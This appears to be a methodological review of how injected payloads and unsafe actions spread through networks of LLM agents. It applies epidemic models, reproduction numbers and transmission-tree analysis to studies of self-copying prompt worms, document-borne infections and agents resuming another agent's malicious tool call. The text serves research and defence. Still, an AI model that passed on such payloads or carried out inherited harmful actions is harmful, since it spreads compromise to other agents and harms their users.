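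Each model attempted every scenario once in each of three conditions. In the normal condition, it received a legitimate task. In the direct condition, it received a malicious request for the forbidden action. In the resumption condition, it inherited another agent's unfinished work on the same malicious request. That agent had already made both inspections and issued the harmful tool call, but the call had not run. The only new instruction was "Continue".

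The researchers used a modified version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals to generate the unsafe trajectories, because natural ones are hard to collect on demand. They fixed one trajectory for each scenario and gave it to every recipient. The pending call never ran by itself, so any harm came from a new action by the recipient.

The table shows the four main model routes, where a route is a model served by a particular provider. An "induced" scenario was harmless after the direct request but harmful after resumption, and a "suppressed" scenario was the reverse.

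| Route | Normal | Direct | Resumption | Paired effect | Induced / suppressed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | +5 points | 2 / 1 | 1.00 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | +45 points | 9 / 0 | 0.004 |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% | +30 points | 7 / 1 | 0.07 |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% | +35 points | 7 / 0 | 0.016 |

The rise from 0–5% to 40–95% overstates the influence of the inherited work, because the trajectory contains a malicious request and some models obey such requests anyway. The direct condition uses the same request word for word, with the same tools, target and starting state, so the paired effect measures what the inherited work adds. The paired effect is the number of induced scenarios minus the number of suppressed ones, divided by 20. For glm-5.3-flash-ioa, that is (7 − 1)/20, or 30 percentage points.

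If inheriting the work made no difference, changes in a scenario's outcome would be equally likely in either direction. All nine changes for deepseek-v4-flash were towards harm. The chance of all nine going the same way would be 1 in 256, which gives the p-value of 0.004. The evidence is weaker for the GLM routes and negligible for Qwen, which had only two scenarios left in which harm could increase. The researchers did not correct the p-values for testing several routes.

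Two further routes could not accept a pending tool call, so the researchers wrote the call out as text. The effects were similar, at 40 and 28 points. The 28-point effect came from a third-party service labelled GPT-5.5, where the provider blocked 3 of the 60 runs. The overall rates differed by 31.6 points, but the researchers used the 27.8-point difference across the 18 scenarios with both results, which avoids mistaking a difference in which runs were blocked for a difference in behaviour.

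The experiment is good evidence that inherited work can make some models act more harmfully, but it doesn't show which part of that work causes this. Wu and colleagues propose testing all eight combinations of the observations, the plan and the pending action, with a harmless pending call as a placebo. The trajectories are also an imperfect substitute for accidental misconduct, because an agent that goes wrong by itself has no malicious user request in its history. A recipient might trust its work more for that reason.

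The experiment also did not show a multi-hop outbreak, because each run had only one handoff. The same paper gives a next-generation matrix for calculating R0, but the experiment did not measure the contact and recovery rates that the matrix requires.

### Timeouts and zero counts

Wu and colleagues also gave two of the routes only part of each trajectory, cutting it off after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the first agent's output. The DeepSeek route caused no harm in any of these 60 runs, but it didn't complete the job safely in any of them either; 22 timed out and 38 ended unresolved. With the full trajectory, it caused harm in 85% of runs. The lack of harm in the runs with partial trajectories may not reflect resistance, because an agent that stalls may be confused or slow, and a longer time limit might turn some harmless runs into harmful ones.

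The GLM route completed the job safely in 14 of its 60 partial runs and caused harm in six. All six were among the 22 runs cut off just after a complete tool call. The other 38 were cut off partway through reasoning or ordinary text. Inheriting a finished action may therefore matter more than the amount of text inherited, although the researchers did not assign the type of cutoff at random.

Studies should count harm, refusals, safe completions, failed attempts and timeouts separately. They should exclude runs that fail because of the provider from the denominator, since a blocked request is not evidence about the agent.

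A true zero also needs an upper bound. Three of the four main routes caused no harm in 20 normal tasks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in 20 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so a rate just below that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of runs with no events

For DeepSeek, which caused harm once in 20 normal tasks, the corresponding bound is about 22%.

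In a population of 100 agents, a spontaneous rate of 13.9% would produce about 14 failures without any transmission. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore too few to rule out independent failure as the cause of a small cluster. Lowering the bound below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and lowering it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The formula assumes independent runs with the same underlying rate, but the 20 scenarios differ considerably, so the 13.9% figure mainly illustrates how little 20 runs can exclude.

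The same caution applies to calling a model immune because none of its agents took up a payload. If those agents were talking to each other, one agent's refusal may have influenced the rest, and there are fewer independent trials than agents.

### Assigning each infection a source

A marker is a random string the researcher creates for one run. An agent is very unlikely to produce it by chance, so its appearance elsewhere shows that information travelled. Wu and colleagues used markers to audit communication paths between supposedly separate test environments. They placed fresh markers in one container and read them from another, after checking that the second container had no copy and that an earlier attempt to read them had failed. No language model took part, so the test showed that a path existed but not whether agents would use it.

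Markers can also track a payload between agents if every document carries a different marker. With a single marker for the whole run, researchers can't tell whether an agent read the seed or another agent's copy. An agent may drop the marker when it paraphrases, so a missing marker doesn't rule out transmission.

Researchers can also trace an infection to its source using logs of what each agent read. In its larger simulations, *Share-Borne AI Virus* logged every document that each of 30 assistants read, over 12 runs with three seed documents each. The researchers dated an infection to the first time step at which an assistant saved the payload's goal to memory or wrote an infected document. They attributed it to the last document the assistant had read before then that was either a seed document or written by an already infected assistant.

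They could check 24 of these links against a separate judgement of the document, and in 23 the document carried the payload. One error in 24 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 18%. The check also can't establish that the document caused the infection, because an assistant may have read two infected documents and the rule always credits the later one. Reading more than one was probably uncommon, because 90% of infected assistants other than the initial seed holders had read no document judged infected before the one credited with infecting them.

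Some infections had no source under the rule. In the worst run, only 58% of infected assistants could be traced back to seed documents. The payload was so specific that it is hard to believe the rest became infected independently. It is more likely that some links were missed or some infections were wrongly dated.

The opposite error is more worrying for behaviour that agents can invent themselves. If many agents take the same shortcut independently, the rule will attribute each case to the earlier offender whose file the agent read last. A researcher could estimate this error by running agents in isolation, pretending afterwards that they had read each other's files, and applying the rule, since every link it found would be false.

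Researchers can also use read logs to tell resistance from lack of exposure. Of the 42 assistants that stayed uninfected in the 12 runs, 25 had never read a document judged infected, though 8 of these 25 had read documents that nobody judged. The other 17 had read at least one document judged infected but did not take up the goal, and 15 of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### The Contagion Tensor and its audit

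Two papers by Liu show how a measure of contagion can respond mostly to other things. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), Liu had three agents judge each other's answers and measured how much each agent's preferences among five reasoning strategies changed. The measure records the size of each change but not its direction, so random verdicts would also register as contagion. Liu put the results in a matrix, calculated its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues), and treated values well above 1 as a sign of a cascade. But the matrix sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so any positive influence between the agents pushes the spectral radius above 1, as Liu acknowledges.

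The spectral radius was 1.299 when the agents had different preferences to pass on, and 1.498 when all three had the same neutral prompt. Liu concludes that the shared base model drives contagion. A simpler explanation is that copies of one model drift the same way even when they have nothing to transmit.

*The Contagion Tensor* (2026) sorts agents' outputs into categories and measures how far each agent's distribution is from an even spread across them. The "tensor" is the table of these distances by agent, time step and medium (text or image). Liu divides the average distance in a connected group by the average among isolated agents, and interprets a ratio above 1 as amplified coupling. The distance alone doesn't measure influence, since an agent that always gives the same answer scores high even if it has never interacted with another agent, so any evidence of influence has to come from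 the comparison with isolated agents.

In a simulation without language models, connected groups had ratios of 0.80 to 0.88 with text and 1.36 to 1.43 with images. Liu then switched off the one piece of code that treated images differently, and the image ratios fell to between 0.81 and 0.90. Isolated agents had even higher ratios with images, 1.48 to 1.55, which fell to about 1 when the code was off. The apparent contagion had therefore come from how the simulator treated images. A useful test for any simulation is to switch off the code that could produce the effect by design and measure again with the same random seeds.

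The paper's audit of Liu's own claims upholds this finding and marks three others as unverified:

- **The spectral radius predicts coupling.** A value of 1.402 was not significantly different from a null baseline (p = 0.59).
- **Combining text and images amplifies coupling in most conditions.** The experiment used text in place of images, and the submitted manuscript had a placeholder where the baseline should have been.
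- **Memory amplifies coupling over time.** The earlier manuscript gave three values for the same condition (0.00, 8.17 and 11.45), and the baseline varied between versions of the experiment.

Liu is less strict about the paper's new results with real models. Text ratios were close to 1 when agents had identical personas, but GPT-4o-mini agents that received images had a ratio of 1.72, which Liu presents as confirming the simulation. The baseline for that ratio was isolated agents working with text, and the paper reports no results for isolated GPT-4o-mini agents working with images. The model may simply answer differently when given an image, which is the kind of explanation the simulation test was designed to detect. The real experiment also used five output categories, a number at which the simulated image effect almost disappears.

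A ratio of 0.88 for text agents with different personas has a similar problem. At every third step, the software moved each agent's output distribution 30% of the way towards the group average. Averaging different distributions brings them closer to an even spread whether or not any agent has influenced another.

A variant that compares agents directly with each other would measure coupling better, but the paper gives two incompatible sets of values for it. For the same simulated image conditions, one table has ratios of about 1.45 to 1.53 and another has 1.06 to 1.15.

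## Fitting a compartmental model to agent data

An infection ratio describes the outcome of one simulation. A compartmental model is meant to explain that outcome with a few rates, such as how often a contact infects an agent and how fast agents recover. If the rates are right, the model should also predict the outcomes of simulations that nobody has run yet, such as ones with ten times as many agents or faster recovery. Gu and colleagues derived such a model for *Agent Smith*, and it is simple enough to build from scratch.

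### From paired chats to an equation

The model tracks c, the share of agents that carry the harmful image in their albums. β is the probability that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it. γ is the probability that a carrier loses the image in a given round.

In each round, N agents form N/2 chats. The questioner is a carrier with probability c and the answerer is clean with probability 1 − c, so a chat produces a new carrier with probability βc(1 − c). All the chats together produce (N/2) × βc(1 − c) new carriers on average, and dividing by N gives the rise in c. Carriers losing the image lower c by γc:

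cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2 − γcₜ

The factor of one half appears because N agents have N/2 chats and the image spreads only from questioner to answerer. If answerers could infect questioners just as easily, twice as many chats could spread the image and the factor would disappear.

For a large population, Gu and colleagues replace the round-by-round equation with a differential equation, which has an exact solution:

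dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is an SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible), because an agent that loses the image can catch it again. While c is small, 1 − c is close to 1 and c grows at a rate of β/2 − γ per round, so the infection spreads only if β > 2γ. The same threshold follows from R0. A carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the question in half of them. Each time it asks, it infects the other agent with probability β. R0 is therefore β/(2γ), which exceeds 1 when β > 2γ.

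Growth stops at c = 1 − 2γ/β, where gains and losses balance. This plateau doesn't depend on the number of seeds. At or below the threshold, the infection dies out from any starting level.

From a single seed, the number of rounds needed to reach a share c is approximately

T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − cβ))]

Only the first term in the brackets contains N. The time to saturation therefore grows with the logarithm of the population, and each doubling of N adds the same number of rounds.

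### A worked example

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, a carrier keeps the image for 10 rounds, asks the question in 5 of them and infects 4 agents, so R0 is 4. The plateau is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. With one seed among 1,000 agents, half are carriers after 2/0.6 × (ln 1,000 + ln 1.5) rounds, or about 24. With one seed among a million, this takes about 47 rounds.

The differential equation slightly overestimates the speed of spread because it lets new carriers infect others immediately, while real ones have to wait for the next round. With the same rates, the round-by-round equation gives a carrier share of 34% at round 24, which first exceeds half at round 27. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with β = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. The round-by-round equation gives 17 more rounds.

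Halving β from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts R0 to 2 and the plateau to 50%. Doubling γ to 0.2 instead has the same effect on both, but the infection grows twice as fast as with the lower β (0.2 per round against 0.1). Making both changes brings the system to the threshold, where the infection dies out slowly. Starting from 75%, the share of carriers would still be 19% after 20 rounds and about 5% after 100.

If a carrier produces the harmful sentence with probability α in a given round, the current infection ratio is αc. An α of 0.95 would lower the visible plateau from 75% to 71%.

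Gu and colleagues report that the theory fits simulations in which they paired 16,384 agents at random and infected them at preset rates. This is a good check of the algebra, but it provides no evidence about how language models behave.

### Choosing the compartments

The main alternatives to SIS differ in what happens to an agent after infection.

| Model | After infection | Long-run course | Agents it could describe |
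|---|---|---|---|
| SI | Stays infected | Infects every agent it can reach | Agents with the payload in a configuration file that nobody cleans |
| SIS | Becomes susceptible again | Dies out or settles at a plateau | Agents that someone resets but doesn't patch |
| SIR | Becomes immune | Dies out, usually before reaching everyone | Agents that someone patches against the payload |
| SIRS | Becomes immune for a while | Dies out or settles at a plateau | Patched agents that lose the patch in a later update |
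| SEIR | Becomes infectious after a delay, then immune | As SIR, but slower | Agents that pass the payload on only in a later session, and that someone then patches |

Epidemiologists choose between these models for similar reasons. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (2025) recommends SIS for infections that leave no lasting immunity, such as the common cold. *Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (2025) treats SIS as the extreme case of SIRS where immunity is very brief, and adds an exposed state when incubation matters.

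SIS suits agents that can be reinfected after a memory reset. *AgentWorm* uses it for its projection but assumes the recovery rate. SEIR needs an extra route from exposed back to susceptible, for agents that read the payload but ignore it.

The meaning of "recovered" also needs care. The single recovered state that Wu and colleagues use is convenient for counting, but it can hide different futures:

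- A patched agent is recovered in the SIR sense, provided that the patch also stops reworded versions of the payload.
- A quarantined agent may still hold the payload. It has only stopped making contacts, so if an operator releases it without cleaning its memory, it returns to the infected state.
- An agent whose memory has rolled over is susceptible again at once.

Some agents that appear to have recovered still carry the infection. In one set of experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues wiped each infected agent's context before it met the next agent, but the payload survived in its files. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) raise a related criticism of defences that circulate a "cure" image, which agents retrieve in preference to the harmful one. An agent protected this way behaves safely, but the harmful image may still be in its album. If the agent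 lost the cure image first, it could relapse without any new contact.

None of the five models has a compartment for infected documents. In one of the 30-assistant simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. An operator could reset every assistant and see no infections until somebody opened the document again. Epidemiologists handle the same problem with cholera by adding a compartment for contaminated water.

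### How each assumption fails in data

The equation for paired chats assumes random mixing, constant rates, a large population and independent contacts. Any of these assumptions can fail, and each failure produces a different pattern in the data.

If mixing isn't random, infections cluster around the seed and occur later in agents farther from it. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulated crowds in which a language model updates each agent's emotions from a description of its neighbours. The simulations tracked alarm rather than unsafe behaviour, but they show this spatial pattern. In a long, narrow lane with four panicked agents at one end, 97% of the agents within 12 metres became alarmed at some point, against 15% in the farthest band. Those that became alarmed did so about a second later for each extra metre from the panicked agents.

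If a rate isn't constant, estimating it separately for each round or each level of infection will show a trend. The recovery rate in *Agent Smith* probably has one. In some runs, each agent's album holds only two images. An agent answers in about half of the rounds and gains one image each time, so the harmful image should drop out after about four rounds, which makes γ about 0.25. With that γ, the model predicts a plateau of 50% even if every possible contact infects. But the current infection ratio in these runs passed 90% at around round 23.

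The likely explanation is that carriers keep receiving fresh copies. Early on, most questioners are clean, and two clean images in a row push the harmful one out. Once most questioners are carriers, two clean images in a row are rare, so γ falls as c rises. In Ma and colleagues' first equation, infected agents have a constant chance of recovery, as in Gu and colleagues' model. In a later equation in the same paper, they recover only by meeting a benign agent. If agents can only be benign or infected, the infection in this later version either disappears or reaches everyone, with no plateau in between, and the threshold no longer includes the factor of two.

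In a small population, runs with the same settings can end very differently. At the rates in the worked example, spread from a single seed has about a 1 in 6 chance of dying out, but the equation always predicts a plateau of 75%. Averaging all the runs, including those that die out, gives a plateau of 62.5%, and fitting the model to that average would give an R0 of 2.7 instead of 4. In an evacuation scenario with 24 agents, Durupinar found the late-stage share of alarmed agents ranged from 0% to 76% across 20 runs.

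If contacts aren't independent, an agent's chance of infection depends on what it has already seen. In the 30-assistant simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions without adopting the goal. In the study's smaller workflows, a clean Luna assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal 69% of the time. If each of the six exposures independently had that chance of infecting the assistant, all six would fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. Perhaps an agent that ignores a payload once tends to keep ignoring it, or perhaps some agents were more resistant because of their tasks and memories. Plotting the adoption rate against the number of earlier exposures would reveal either effect but wouldn't distinguish between them.

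### Exponential and near-linear growth

Infection in paired chats grows exponentially at first, because each carrier meets a random agent every round and nearly all agents are still uninfected. In the worked example, the number of carriers doubles every two to three rounds.

In the document-sharing simulations, by contrast, infections grew almost linearly. With 30 assistants and three seed documents, about one new assistant became infected every two time steps. The researchers argue that the supply of infected documents limited the spread. Across the smaller workflows, a clean assistant's chance of taking up the goal from an infected document was between 69% and 100%, depending on the base model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents it read were infected. The workflow also fixed who read what and when, and the correlation between an assistant's first turn and the time of its infection was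 0.96. An assistant in such a workflow can't spread the payload faster than its user asks for documents.

This explanation is plausible, but the straight line is weak evidence for it. Three seeds are already 10% of the population, which leaves little room for exponential growth to show. An ordinary epidemic curve that starts at 10% and reaches 90% at step 50 stays within about 5 percentage points of a straight line, or 1.5 assistants out of 30. The timing data are much better evidence. To learn about growth from the shape of the curve, a researcher would need the same three seeds in a population of several hundred.

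### What a good fit leaves open

Some studies set the rates in advance instead of fitting them to data. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) spreads an extremist narrative through a network of agents by an SIR rule with β set to 0.45 and γ to 0.1. "Infected" means only that the narrative has reached an agent. The resulting curve is an input to the experiment, so it can't be evidence of how readily agents infect one another.

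Even a nearly perfect fit can leave the rates undetermined. For example, the population with β = 0.8, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.95 has almost the same infection curve as one where β = 0.6, agents never recover and carriers produce the harmful sentence 71% of the time. In both, the infection ratio grows at 0.3 per round and levels off at 71%. The curves have the same shape and lie about one round apart, a gap that no realistic amount of data would reveal if the researcher recorded only harmful sentences. Yet R0 is 4 in the first population and infinite in the second, so a filter that blocked 80% of transmissions would end the first outbreak but only slow the second.

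The curve does show how much extra recovery would stop the spread. The extra recovery needed equals the early growth rate, so raising γ by 0.3 brings both populations to the threshold. To separate β, γ and α, the researcher has to measure at least one of them directly, for example by checking albums for the image as well as counting harmful sentences.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a network version of the model to groups of five agents. In this version, each agent has its own probability of infection, which depends only on the agents whose messages it reads. They planted a random codeword in one agent and looked for it in the others' output over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. The errors were small, typically 3 to 7 percentage points, but each fit adjusted two parameters to match four points on a curve and took its starting level from the data.

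The fitted values are a better test of the model than the errors. β is supposed to be the chance that one message passes on the codeword, and the network part of the model is supposed to account for the layout. If both worked as intended, β would be similar in every layout. It was 0.92 in a one-way chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 when every agent read every other. If each agent in the fully connected group has a 20% chance of being infected, the group's own β gives a clean agent a 26% chance of infection in the next round, while the chain's β gives 56%. β may vary partly because the fit starts every agent at the group's average infection level, which discards where in the chain the codeword was.

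The recovery rates, all between 0 and 0.025, are no more reliable. Once all five agents in a trial had produced the codeword, Xie and colleagues counted them as infected in every later round, so the data could not show any recovery after that point. They also propose that an error grows if β times the network's spectral radius exceeds the recovery rate. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so by this criterion the codeword should not have spread along it, but it reached 92% of the agents. This is possible because a payload can pass down a chain once without the feedback needed for sustained exponential growth.

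Durupinar's comparison of SIS with SIR is more informative, because neither model fits well. In the evacuation scenario, the average share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell to a plateau of 22% after the crowd reached safety. The typical error was 7.6 percentage points for SIS and 12.8 for SIR. But SIS can't reproduce the peak, because an SIS curve that starts below its plateau never rises above it. The rates probably changed when the agents reached the safe area.

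SIR could only imitate the lasting plateau by making recovery extremely slow, which pushed its R0 to 5.0. The SIS fits to individual runs had a median R0 of 1.4. The same crowd therefore appears mildly or highly contagious depending on whether the researcher assumes immunity. (The paper gives an interquartile range of 0.18 to 0.34 for R0, which can't be right, because the median lies outside it. Those numbers would make sense as plateaus.)

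### Testing a fit on new layouts and sizes

A fit is more convincing if it also predicts data it wasn't fitted to. With Xie and colleagues' data, a researcher could estimate β from the chain and the star, then use that value to predict the curve for the fully connected group. The fitted values are so far apart that the prediction would probably fail, which would show that the fitted β partly reflects the layout.

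Varying the population size also tests the model. At the rates in the worked example, going from 256 to 1,024 agents with one seed should delay the outbreak by about five rounds and leave the plateau unchanged. Gu and colleagues ran both sizes and found that the outbreak took longer in the larger population, as the model predicts, but they did not compare the delay with one predicted from fitted rates. Their million-agent run can't test whether the delay grows with the logarithm of population size, because they kept the starting share at 1 in 1,024.

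The comparison should include a model without contagion. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) uses one in which every susceptible individual has the same constant risk, however many others are infected, which for agents would represent independent failures. This model's curve can resemble that of an epidemic that starts from a high level, so one run may not distinguish contagion from independent failure. Varying the number of seeds would distinguish them, because doubling the seeds roughly doubles the early infections if the payload is contagious but has no effect if agents fail independently.

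The prediction should be a range rather than a single curve. A researcher can simulate the fitted model many times as a random process, using the actual number of agents, and check how many of the new experimental runs fall within the simulated range. With five or 24 agents that range will be wide, so the test will be easy to pass.

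## Estimating a reproduction number

Very different values of R0 can fit the same curve of infections over time, so most researchers estimate R0 more directly. Some multiply the number of contacts an infected agent makes by the chance that a contact infects. Others log a simulation and count how many agents each infected agent infected. If the population contains several kinds of agent, a matrix can combine the infection rates between them. Each method should give the average number of agents that one infected agent infects, but papers also use the name R0 for other quantities, which can differ greatly from this average.

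### Contacts multiplied by the adoption rate

The simplest estimate multiplies the adoption rate by the number of contacts an agent makes while it is infected. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false answer in one of six agents running on grok-4.3 and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. A third of exposed neighbours accepted the answer in every layout, so the average rose only because the agent had more contacts.

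The design produced that constant third. The prompt told each agent how reliable its own source and the neighbour's report were, and the model always chose the more reliable one. Only two of the six agents had a source less reliable than the report. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how readily agents believe one another.

The effect of adding links on R also depends on whether each agent's total communication grows with the number of links. In this experiment it did, because every link carried a full message. Niu and colleagues prove that adding links leaves R unchanged if each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours and all agents are equally susceptible.

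Some results give only an adoption rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration of *Morris-II*, a self-copying prompt that spreads through email assistants, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Calculating R from this rate also requires the number of messages an infected assistant sends.

### Three quantities called R0 in *AgentWorm*

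*AgentWorm* projects how its payload would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw assistants. It assumes that each infected agent contacts 5 others per interaction cycle, and multiplies this by the measured success rate, which was 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant base model, and 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5, the least resistant. The results, 2.0 and 4.2, are new infections per infected agent per cycle, which the paper calls R0.

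But in the baseline projection, operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an average infection lasts 20 cycles. R0 is usually defined as the number of infections an agent causes over its whole infectious life, which would make it 40 to 84.

The paper also calculates an SIS ratio, by converting the per-cycle figures to continuous rates and dividing one by the other:

SIS ratio = ln(1 + new infections per cycle) / −ln(1 − recovery rate)

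For Minimax-M2.5, the ratio is ln 5.2 divided by −ln 0.95, or 1.65/0.051, about 32. It is lower than lifetime offspring because the continuous model lets new infections spread within the same cycle, so a lower rate produces the same growth. As in any SIS model, the plateau is 1 minus the reciprocal of the ratio.

| Quantity | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per cycle | 2.0 | 4.2 |
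| SIS ratio, 5% recovery | 21 | 32 |
| Lifetime offspring, 5% recovery | 40 | 84 |
| Plateau, 5% recovery | 95% | 97% |
| SIS ratio, 50% recovery | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Lifetime offspring, 50% recovery | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Plateau, 50% recovery | 37% | 58% |

An outbreak can sustain itself even if each infected agent causes fewer than one new infection per cycle, because agents can stay infected for many cycles. For example, at the average success rate of 0.63, an infected agent with one contact per cycle would cause 0.63 new infections per cycle. With a 5% chance of recovery per cycle, it would infect about 13 agents before recovering, and the paper's formula gives a plateau of 90%.

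The plateau depends much more on when cleaning happens at 50% recovery than at 5%. At 50%, if agents infected during a cycle can't be cleaned until the next one, a direct round-by-round calculation gives plateaus of 60% and 66% instead of 37% and 58%. If cleaning also catches new infections, the calculation gives 34% and 48%. At 5% recovery, all these versions give between 94% and 97%.

The researchers measured the success rates, and persistence by restarting infected agents. They assumed everything else in the projection: the five contacts, the recovery rates, and a population that mixes freely and runs on one base model. They didn't say how long a cycle lasts, so the projection doesn't give a speed in hours or days.

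Even the measured part depends on the protocol. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. Counting only first attempts lowers the success rates to 0.22 and 0.62, and new infections per cycle to 1.1 and 3.1. Counting every agent that passed the payload on, whether or not its commands ran, raises new infections per cycle to about 2.8 and 4.8.

### Counting offspring in a transmission tree

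If logs record who infected whom, a researcher can count each infected agent's offspring, meaning the agents it infected directly, and take the average. This requires no assumption about contacts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* did this for its 12 simulations of 30 assistants, after assigning each infection to the last infected document that the assistant had read.

Averaging offspring over all infected agents would not give a useful reproduction number. Each agent in a tree has at most one parent, and the initial seed holders have none, so there are always fewer offspring than infected agents and the average is below 1 however contagious the payload is. In these simulations, 318 assistants became infected and 286 of them were not initial seed holders, so the overall average can't have been much above 0.9.

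The researchers therefore calculated R separately for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, when most of the others were still uninfected. It ranged from 1.32 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 2.12 for Kimi-K2.6. For assistants infected in steps 16 to 30, it was between 0.41 and 0.94. R fell partly because assistants infected later had less time to infect others before the simulation ended.

The early values probably understate R0. The median generation interval, the time between an agent's infection and an infection it causes, was 9 or 10 steps depending on the model. Many of the infections caused by early cases would therefore have appeared around step 20, when 28% to 43% of the population was already infected. Population size also limited early R. The three DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulations had 90 assistants and 29 early infections, so early R could not have exceeded about 3 even if those 29 had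 infected everyone.

Attribution errors also bias R: infections with no identified source lower it, and independent failures credited to another agent raise it.

### Superspreading and the dispersion parameter

An average R of 2 could mean that every agent infects two others, or that one agent in ten infects 20 and the rest infect none. Epidemiologists describe the difference with a dispersion parameter, k, from the negative binomial distribution. A small k means a few cases cause most of the infections. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* explains that when k is close to 0, most cases infect nobody or one person, even if R0 is high. A very large k means all cases are equally infectious, and the number each one infects varies only by chance.

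Across the 12 simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, k was 0.79. It was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.18 for GPT-OSS-120B and over 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all infected assistants, 53% infected no one, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its simulation.

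These percentages make transmission look more concentrated than it was. If all agents were equally infectious and averaged 0.9 offspring, about 41% would still infect no others by chance, and the top 20% would cause slightly over half of transmissions. The 69% should be compared with that share of transmissions rather than with 20%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the top 20% caused 49%, about what chance alone would produce.

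Late infections also make transmission look more concentrated, because agents infected late had little time to infect others. Among assistants infected by step 30, 43% infected no one and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions. The same problem affects research on human disease. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* reports values of k about ten times higher when the analysis leaves out cases at the ends of the trees. A comparison between agents and a human disease is fair only if both analyses treat those cases the same way.

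### Putting an interval on R

Superspreading makes R harder to estimate, because the average depends heavily on whether the sample happens to include a superspreader. *Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* gives the variance of the number of offspring as R + R²/k. The standard error of an average over n infected agents is therefore:

Standard error = √((R + R²/k) / n)

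An approximate 95% interval is R plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For Kimi-K2.6, the variance is 2.12 + 2.12²/0.37, or 14.3. Dividing by 25 early infections and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.76, so the interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.6. The table applies the same formula to the other models in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

| Base model | Early infections | Early R | k | Approximate 95% interval |
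|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | over 1,000 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 0.6 to 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.62 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| All four | 103 | 1.66 | 0.79 | 1.2 to 2.1 |

By this calculation, only the pooled estimate has an interval that excludes 1. The differences between models are far too small to rank them by R. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest estimate because one assistant infected 19 others. The other 24 early infections led to an average of 1.4 new infections each.

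In all 12 simulations, at least 60% of assistants became infected, which is further evidence that R was above 1 at the start, but this doesn't make the individual values more precise. The formula probably also understates the uncertainty, because it treats infected agents in the same simulation as independent. A better method is to bootstrap whole simulations, drawing them at random with replacement and recalculating R each time. But three simulations per model give only ten distinct combinations, so a reliable interval for each model would need many more simulations.

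A study estimating R should include outbreaks that died out. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* selects simulated outbreaks that kept going, because its subject is emerging epidemics. Doing the same when estimating R would make the estimate too high, because outbreaks that happened to spread quickly at first are more likely to survive.

When R is the product of a success rate and a number of contacts, an interval on the success rate covers only part of the uncertainty. The Kimi-K2.5 success rate in *AgentWorm* comes from 450 trials, so new infections per cycle would be between about 1.8 and 2.2 if the assumed five contacts per cycle were correct. With one contact the figure would be 0.4, and with ten it would be 4. Reporting R for a range of plausible contact numbers is more honest than putting a narrow interval around one assumed value.

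### The next-generation matrix

A single average can mislead when agents differ in how much they spread and to whom. A next-generation matrix keeps a separate count for each pair of types. Wu and colleagues define one for agent sessions:

K_ba = (λ_a→b / γ_a) × E_z[q_a→b(z)], and R0 = ρ(K)

- **K_ba** is the average number of type-b sessions that one infected type-a session infects.
- **λ_a→b** is the rate at which an infected type-a session passes material to type-b sessions.
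- **γ_a** is the rate at which infected type-a sessions recover, whether by correcting themselves or because somebody resets or quarantines them. Dividing λ by γ gives the number of handoffs during an average infection.
- **z** is the "dose": how much of the unsafe work the recipient gets, where that work breaks off, and whether it includes a complete action.
- **q_a→b(z)** is the probability that a type-b session takes up the unsafe plan after receiving dose z. E_z averages this over the doses that sessions actually receive.
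- **ρ(K)** is the spectral radius of the matrix.

With only one type, the formula reduces to handoffs multiplied by the adoption rate.

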